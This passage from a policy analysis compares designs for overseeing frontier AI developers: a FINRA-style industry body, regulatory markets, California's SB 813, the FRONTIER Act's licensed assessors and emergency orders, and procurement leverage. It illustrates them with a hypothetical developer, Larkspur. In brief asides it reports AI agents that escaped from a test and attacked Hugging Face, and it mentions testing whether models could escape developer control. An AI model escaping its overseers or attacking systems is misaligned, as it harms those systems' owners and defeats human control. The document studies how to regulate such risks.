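| Is membership compulsory? | Yes, for companies with a model trained on at least 10²⁶ operations | Not at first, but later a condition of releasing a model in the United States | Not reported, but it is for FINRA, the plan's model |
| Who can stop a release? | The industry body, if a model fails its tests; the supervisor can suspend a model after release | The body would review models up to 30 days before release, but the plan names no enforcer | No enforcer named |
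| Who hears appeals? | The body's board, then the supervisor, then a federal court | Not described | Not described |
| Which agency supervises? | A new agency in the Commerce Department | A federal agency | The SEC |

Thomas complains that the other plans don't describe who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that disputed or ignored a decision. The answers determine whether a private body has a usable backstop.

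If review starts out voluntary, it will probably attract the developers with the least to hide. Making it a condition of release would bring in the others but would miss models that a company uses only internally. Models can do harm before release, as when agents that had escaped from a test attacked Hugging Face. Thomas would therefore require developers to pass the safety tests before using a model internally, as well as before releasing it.

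### Who would write the rules and pay for them?

Thomas expects that an industry body, left alone, would write just enough rules to satisfy the law. He would let the supervisor order the body to write a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, and let the supervisor write the rule itself if the body's version wasn't good enough. FERC can order a standard for the electricity industry but can't write one.

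The supervisor would come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing centre in the Commerce Department. Thomas prefers it to the SEC, which knows how to supervise a private body but lacks the experts and security clearances to judge whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

Speed is supposed to be the main advantage of a private body. In April, Thomas wanted small changes, such as updated tests, to take effect immediately, though the agency could suspend them later. By July, he had concluded that the private nondelegation doctrine required the agency to approve every new rule first. The Cato Institute commentary warns that such control brings back the delays the private regulator was meant to avoid.

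Funding is another difficulty. The Council on Foreign Relations compares an industry-funded evaluator to the credit-rating agencies, which lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis after taking fees from the companies whose debt they rated. Thomas would instead charge the companies that sell computing power, which would pass the cost on to everyone who uses AI. No single developer could then threaten to withhold the body's budget. But Google, Microsoft and Amazon both sell computing power and develop models, so some developers would still be funding the body.

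The Council's article suggests that AI companies pay for shared testing equipment, but that only money from outside the industry fund the work of deciding what "safe" means. This protects the standard better than Thomas's levy does, though somebody would have to find the outside money every year.

Neither arrangement solves the problem of measuring whether a model is dangerous. The Council's article points out that there is no settled science of testing frontier models, and that a certificate can go out of date when a developer changes the model. Unlike a FINRA examiner checking whether a broker took a customer's money, an AI examiner may run every available test and still not know the answer.

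### An independent board and the Constitution

Thomas would give independent governors two or three more seats than the industry. Developers would elect the industry's governors. A new independent governor would need support from a majority of each group, so neither group could fill the independent seats alone. Governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. He thinks this protection matters more since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, because presidents can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will but could not dismiss the governors of a private board.

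Morgan, of the Washington Legal Foundation, sees that as the constitutional defect. He considers FINRA unconstitutional under the Appointments Clause and thinks an AI version would be too. He adds that the president must be able to dismiss officers who enforce federal law. No court has accepted his conclusion about FINRA. But Thomas's replies to the nondelegation problem, such as letting the agency approve rules and hear appeals, don't answer Morgan's objection, because they concern the agency's power over the body's decisions, not who appoints its staff. The more firmly Congress protected the board from the president, the more the design would depend on courts rejecting Morgan's argument.

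### One body or several

The Cato Institute commentary says private experts can help but questions whether FINRA is a good model. An AI version might write standards, inspect labs, judge disputes and block releases, which require different skills, and one decision could cost a major company billions of dollars. The commentary instead proposes several private bodies, each overseen by an agency with expertise in its subject. A body for cyber risks might answer to the federal cybersecurity agency, and one for biological risks to the health department. CAISI would set a minimum standard for all of them. Government agencies would keep the power to punish companies and stop releases, or would promptly review the private bodies' decisions to do so before they took effect.

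Specialists would probably test models more competently. But the same general-purpose model can write computer viruses and answer questions about biological ones, so its developer would need several approvals. It is also unclear which existing agency would supervise tests of whether a model could escape its developer's control. The commentary concedes that companies might look for the most lenient body, and relies on CAISI's minimum to prevent this.

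Thomas also acknowledges that an AI body might have a dozen members, each with great political influence, while FINRA has more than 3,000. He expects a small group to be easier to watch, since a fraudster can't hide in it. But twelve companies can also quietly agree on weak rules more easily than 3,000 can.

Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, made the more basic objection, in a September 2026 paper for the Roosevelt Institute, that self-regulation would displace public regulation. Once a private body exists, Congress has less reason to pay for government experts who could do the work. Thomas replies that Congress could in theory give an ordinary agency the same advantages, but never has. Good AI engineers cost about $1 million a year, and Congress doesn't let civil servants earn that. This is a fair point about hiring, but it answers only part of Steele's objection. The supervisor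 needs its own experts to know when the private body is wrong, and it would have to hire them under the rules that Thomas considers unworkable.

### Regulatory markets and California's version

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed an alternative called "regulatory markets". The government would set a target, such as a maximum level of risk, and license private regulators to achieve it. Each company would have to hire one of these regulators, which would compete to find cheaper and better ways of meeting the target.

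Thomas objects that the government couldn't tell whether the private regulators' results were valid without running its own tests, so two sets of experts would do the same work. But if the government repeated one assessment in ten, chosen at random, it would do only a tenth of the work, and no private regulator would know which of its results the government would check.

Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, adapted the idea in a 2025 paper, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. In his version, developers choose whether to take part. A private body authorised by the government certifies developers that meet its standards, and certification protects them from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models.

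California took up a similar design in SB 813. Thomas described the bill as it stood in April 2026, before it became law. Under that version, a state commission would license "independent verification organizations", which could grant liability benefits to the companies they verified. Thomas criticised the bill because participation was voluntary, so it couldn't stop a developer from gaining an advantage by staying out. A separate California measure, AB 1405, began in 2025 as a bill to make AI auditors enrol with a state agency and to let the public report their misconduct.

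### What liability protection does

Ball's liability protection gives companies a reason to join a voluntary scheme beyond reputation and the fear of new laws, the only incentives Responsible Care had. A developer might face a 1% chance each year of having to pay $2 billion because a customer misused its model, an expected annual cost of $20 million. If certification costs $5 million and removes that risk, the developer will probably sign up.

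Protection also weakens the developer's reason to do more than the certifier asks. An extra safeguard might cost $1 million and reduce the chance of the $2 billion payment from 1% to 0.9%. Without protection, the safeguard saves the developer $2 million on average and is worth buying, but a certified developer saves nothing. Ball's design therefore depends on the private body asking for the right safeguards, because the threat of lawsuits no longer gives developers a reason to add any that it misses. Victims may also be left without compensation.

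The loss of deterrence is smaller for the worst disasters. Thomas points out that developers already ignore much of the cost of a catastrophe because they know they couldn't pay it. But a company that can't pay a judgment also has little reason to value protection from it, so offering that protection does less to attract developers to the scheme.

If the government withdraws the private body's authorisation because of one developer's safety failure, every developer in that body can lose its protection. Members therefore have a reason to watch one another, much as nuclear utilities do. Thomas thinks this fails when a body has only a few members, since there would be little peer pressure. The government might also hesitate to withdraw authorisation because doing so would punish careful developers along with the careless one, a case of what Ayres and Braithwaite warn about, penalties too drastic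 to use.

### Competing to be lenient

A developer that can choose its assessor may choose the one most likely to approve its model. An assessor might, for example, earn $10 million a year from the developer and lose the contract if it is too strict. If it approves an unsafe model, there may be a 5% chance that the government finds out and withdraws the assessor's licence, which is worth $100 million. Approving the model would then cost the assessor $5 million on average and save it $10 million. The assessor would reject the model only if the chance of losing its licence were above 10%.

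Competition could also push standards up. Customers and insurers may trust a strict assessor's approval more, so a developer that wants their business might pay extra for it. Fathom, a group that campaigns for independent verification, argues that competition will lead assessors to improve their methods while the threat of losing a licence keeps them honest. This is plausible for problems that are discovered quickly, but an assessor can keep collecting fees for years before anyone notices that its assessment of the risk of a rare catastrophe was weak.

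### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal proposal, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would require the biggest companies to undergo licensed assessment. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier also carries the duties of those below it.

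| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over the past 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework, hire a compliance auditor every year, register with the government and regularly report internal risks |
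| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over the past 36 months | Hire a licensed assessor for continuing review |

Under the bill, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, which the state laws don't do. The bill also counts any loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident, even if nobody gets hurt. The attack on Hugging Face would fit this definition much more easily than California's.

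The compliance auditor checks whether a company follows its framework, as in Illinois. The assessor has the harder job of judging whether the framework and the company's safeguards are adequate. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, favors this approach because Congress wouldn't have to put technical standards into a law that would soon be out of date.

The bill defines adequate safeguards as those that make a model's expected benefits greater than its catastrophic risk. Under this test, a model with $100 billion in expected benefits could pass despite a 5% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, because the expected loss would be $50 billion. The assessor would also have to estimate both the benefits and the risk, and an assessor who wanted to please a client could easily choose a high figure for the benefits.

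The bill guards against lenient assessments mainly through licensing. To get a licence, an organisation must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit its testing methods for approval. At least every six months, it must send a report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't quietly negotiate the findings afterwards. The Under Secretary can order another assessment to check the results. An assessor loses its licence if a model it verified turns out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had reported the problem and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer didn't carry out.

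Several weaknesses remain. The developer still chooses the assessor, and few companies would meet the $5 billion and $10 billion thresholds, so losing one client could ruin an assessor. Ball proposed protecting developers from lawsuits over catastrophes, but the bill protects assessors instead. Injured people and their families could sue an assessor only if its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Without some protection, few organisations would risk assessing a model that might do billions of dollars of damage, but under this protection a careless assessor would have little to lose except its licence.

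### A developer that refuses to wait

Larkspur, the hypothetical developer that left its model online, shows how the FRONTIER Act would work. It is now a very large developer and plans to release a new model in ten days. Its assessor decides that the model's safeguards wouldn't stop users from getting help with a biological weapon and recommends a delay, but Larkspur refuses.

If the assessor doesn't consider the danger imminent, it has seven days to send a supplemental report to Larkspur and the Commerce Department. Larkspur then has seven days to explain what it will do, and the assessor has another seven to say whether that is enough. Larkspur must send the department its response and the assessor's opinion within 21 days of receiving the report. The exchange can take 28 days, but Larkspur releases the model on the tenth day.

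The bill does not require the assessor's approval before a release, and its list of penalized violations does not include ignoring the assessor's advice. The Commerce Department must write rules about when corrective action is mandatory, which might narrow this gap. The Attorney General could also ask a court to stop the release if it broke Larkspur's own framework, but that again depends on what Larkspur had promised.

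The process is much faster if the assessor finds an imminent catastrophic risk. The assessor must then refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can issue a provisional order to suspend or restrict the model, normally after giving Larkspur notice and a chance to fix the problem. If there is no time for that, the Secretary can act without notice. The order takes effect as soon as Larkspur receives it, so the government could stop the release days before it is due.

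Larkspur has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide the case within 30 days of the request. The provisional order expires after 45 days at most. If both sides used all their time, the Secretary would have five days left to issue a final order, which lasts 90 days and can be renewed on new findings. Larkspur could challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington, but the model would stay suspended unless the court decided otherwise.

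Breaking an order can cost up to $10 million a day. That might not deter a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, or about $55 million a day. The other sanctions are stronger deterrents. A court must order compliance if the Attorney General shows that a company has broken an order or is about to, and anyone who wilfully violates an order can go to prison for up to ten years.

The assessor must make the referral, but the Secretary has no deadline for acting on it and may do nothing. The bill brings the chance of referral (h in the deterrence condition) close to one for the gravest dangers that the assessor recognises, but the chance that the state acts (a) depends on one political appointee. Thomas's July article describes the Commerce Department as leaning towards industry.

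Much would also depend on the meaning of "imminent". The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of mass harm. A Secretary could argue that any model that poses such a risk today poses a "present" one. Larkspur would answer that no attack was close, and that the Secretary's reading makes "imminent" meaningless. The Secretary might well win, because the court would overturn the order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. But an assessor who is unsure what the word means may hesitate to make the referral.

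Thomas's industry body would have a simpler case because Larkspur would need to pass the safety tests before release. Releasing the model without passing them would itself be the violation, so nobody would have to prove that a catastrophe was near. But Thomas sets no deadlines for his three stages of appeal. Courts might also make the industry body wait for a similar review, as suggested by the ruling that FINRA probably can't expel a broker before the SEC has reviewed the case. Delaying a release for a few weeks is less final than closing a brokerage, though, so a court might allow it.

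### How much power should the Secretary have?

The bill would make emergency orders the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. It would also require the Secretary to state the reasons for an order and the conditions for lifting it. These provisions address most of the objections to June's improvised export controls, though officials could still restrict a model for other reasons.

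Anthropic and some legislators have preferred direct government review to a FINRA-style body, but Anthropic's position on the government's powers is less clear. The blogger thezvi, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, attacked a draft bill that the company was reportedly showing to lawmakers. He called it similar to the FRONTIER Act, but with weaker enforcement and a broader override of state laws. Charlie Bullock, a commentator he quotes, found that the draft gave the government almost no power to make rules and weakened its emergency powers. The draft did improve auditors' access to information and would keep them employed continuously.

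Bullock offers a reason other than self-interest for the weaker powers. The power to write rules and shut down models is the one a president could most easily abuse against a disliked AI company. The risk is real, but removing the emergency power would leave Larkspur free to release its model. Narrower definitions and quicker access to a court would limit abuse while weakening safety less. Under the bill as introduced, a developer can challenge a provisional order in court only on constitutional grounds until a final order replaces it.

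### The November rewrite

The July bill would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers for outside auditing, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as the bill's targets. The bill would leave in place state laws that don't single out AI developers, such as the nuisance and unfair competition laws behind California's suit against OpenAI. A voluntary scheme like SB 813 might also survive, since it imposes no duty on developers that don't join.

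On 19 November, Trahan released an outline of her rewrite, which would override only weaker state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She hadn't published the full text by the end of the month. The change would matter in Larkspur's case because a state could add the missing rule that a developer must wait for its assessor's approval. It would also reduce support from companies that want one national standard.

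In September, Obernolte said he hoped for a committee hearing in November and thought a combined AI bill could be ready for a vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Even with a quick vote, enforcement would take time, because Commerce would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the biggest developers would have a year to hire an assessor after the department licensed the first one able to take clients.

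### Using government contracts as the backstop

Aram Gavoor, a law professor at George Washington University, argues that government procurement can serve as a backstop without a new agency. Federal departments could refuse to buy AI services from a developer that didn't follow an industry body's standards. Thomas suggests a similar first step. The president would use the Defense Production Act, which can shield voluntary agreements from antitrust claims, to let developers form an early version of the industry body. The body would write testing guidelines for CAISI to approve, and departments would make compliance a condition of their contracts.

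This could start sooner than a licensing system, and it would give the companies some commercial reason to keep their promises under the White House accord. A contract can also set precise requirements, let the government inspect, and specify the consequences of a breach. This is a little like how the nuclear utilities' insurer makes INPO membership a condition of cover.

But a contract gives the government power only over a company that wants to keep it. If Larkspur earns $300 million a year from federal contracts and expects $500 million from releasing its model early, it will give up the contracts. A developer that sells nothing to the government risks only future sales. The departments may also depend on the model themselves, so cancelling the contract would hurt them too. Even if the government cancels, the model stays on sale to everyone else.
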